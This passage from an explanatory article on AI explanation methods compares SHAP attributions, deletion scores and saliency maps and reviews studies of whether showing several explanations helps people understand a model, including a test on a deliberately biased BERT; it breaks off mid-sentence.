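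The most convincing test used two versions of BERT that answered questions about a passage. The researchers had trained one only on passages with the answer in the first sentence, so they knew it was biased. Explanations of the biased model consistently gave the first sentence about half of the total attribution, compared with around 10% in most cases for the other model. The procedure could distinguish the two models.

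Another experiment shows how much still depends on how people interpret the attributions. An image classifier labeled a red shape as big or small compared with the shapes around it, with 91.5% accuracy. The correct label depended only on the red shape, the largest shape and the smallest one, but these three usually received less than half of the SHAP attribution. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied on misleading patterns.

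That may be true, but SHAP could also give credit to other shapes when the classifier works perfectly. SHAP is based on how the output changes when parts of the image are missing, and if the largest shape is missing, a medium one becomes the largest and affects the answer. Removing the other shapes from real images and checking whether the predictions change would be a more direct test.

The procedure has other limits, some of which its developers acknowledge. It assumes the attributions are reasonably correct, because a consistent error in them would look like a pattern in the model's behavior. The developers tried it only with SHAP. Small changes to the hypothesis can change the result, and the procedure can only test hypotheses that someone has already thought of. It is meant to reduce its users' false beliefs, but the experiments didn't test whether it does.

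*Shared Interest* (2022) describes a less formal way to study many inputs, which is to measure how well each saliency map matches human reasoning and then sort and group the inputs by these measures. An analyst can then see whether a suspicious map is typical or rare. A close match shows that a map is plausible but not that it is correct, so the sorted list is most useful for finding cases to test further.

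### Showing more than one explanation

Another remedy is to show several explanations of the same prediction. In principle, a second chart can supply exactly what the first lacks. Deletion scores, which record how much the output falls when one word is removed, separate the two sentiment models:

| Score | Model in which the words interact | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| "not": Shapley value | +0.35 | +0.35 |
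| "not": deletion score | +0.90 | +0.35 |
| "bad": Shapley value | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| "bad": deletion score | +0.50 | −0.05 |

The two kinds of score agree for the additive model and differ by 0.55 for the other, which is half of the interaction between the words. With two words, any difference means the words interact. In longer texts, several interactions can cancel out, so agreement is weaker evidence that the words don't interact.

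Readers benefit from having both charts only if they know that the two answer different questions. Otherwise they may decide that one chart is broken, or choose the one they like better. This is a serious obstacle, because few of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues surveyed could explain the axis of even one chart.

Experiments with combined explanations have had mixed results, and most did not test what people believed about the model. Highlights helped people reject wrong film genres when confidence scores were also shown. A pie chart with common phrases helped people understand puzzling words. Letting people request extra explanations did not reliably correct unsupported conclusions about credit decisions.

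In the studies covered by *How explainable AI affects human performance*, saliency maps worked better when combined with other explanations, but most of those studies were presenting a new method. The practitioners studied by Balayn and colleagues also used several kinds of explanation, both pictures and text, in whatever order suited them. Some found the amount of information overwhelming. Since everyone had all the explanations, the study can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes with less information.

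In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) argues that no single form of explanation is enough for every task. The thesis covers highlights, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Highlights point to evidence in the input, while the other two can describe how that evidence leads to the answer. But those descriptions can sound convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer, so agreement between a highlight and a written explanation doesn't prove that either is correct.

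Sun also distinguishes highlights that score single words from those that score pairs of words or longer phrases. In a fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence, and the match matters more than either occurrence alone. A display of pairs could also show the interaction of +1.10 between "not" and "bad", which would let readers tell the two sentiment models apart without a second attribution method.

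The thesis includes a user study of how evidence and explanations help people check a model's fact-checking verdicts. Whether several explanations give people more accurate beliefs about how the model works is a different question, because someone can correctly reject a verdict after reading the evidence and still be wrong about why the model gave it.

A direct test could use pairs of models like the two in the "not bad" example, which have identical Shapley charts but respond differently to edits. Some participants would see only the Shapley chart, some would also see deletion scores, and some would see the Shapley chart with a warning about what it can't show. All would then predict what happens when a word is deleted and say how sure they are. If the deletion scores only added confusion, participants who saw them would be less confident but no more accurate than those who saw only the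 Shapley chart.
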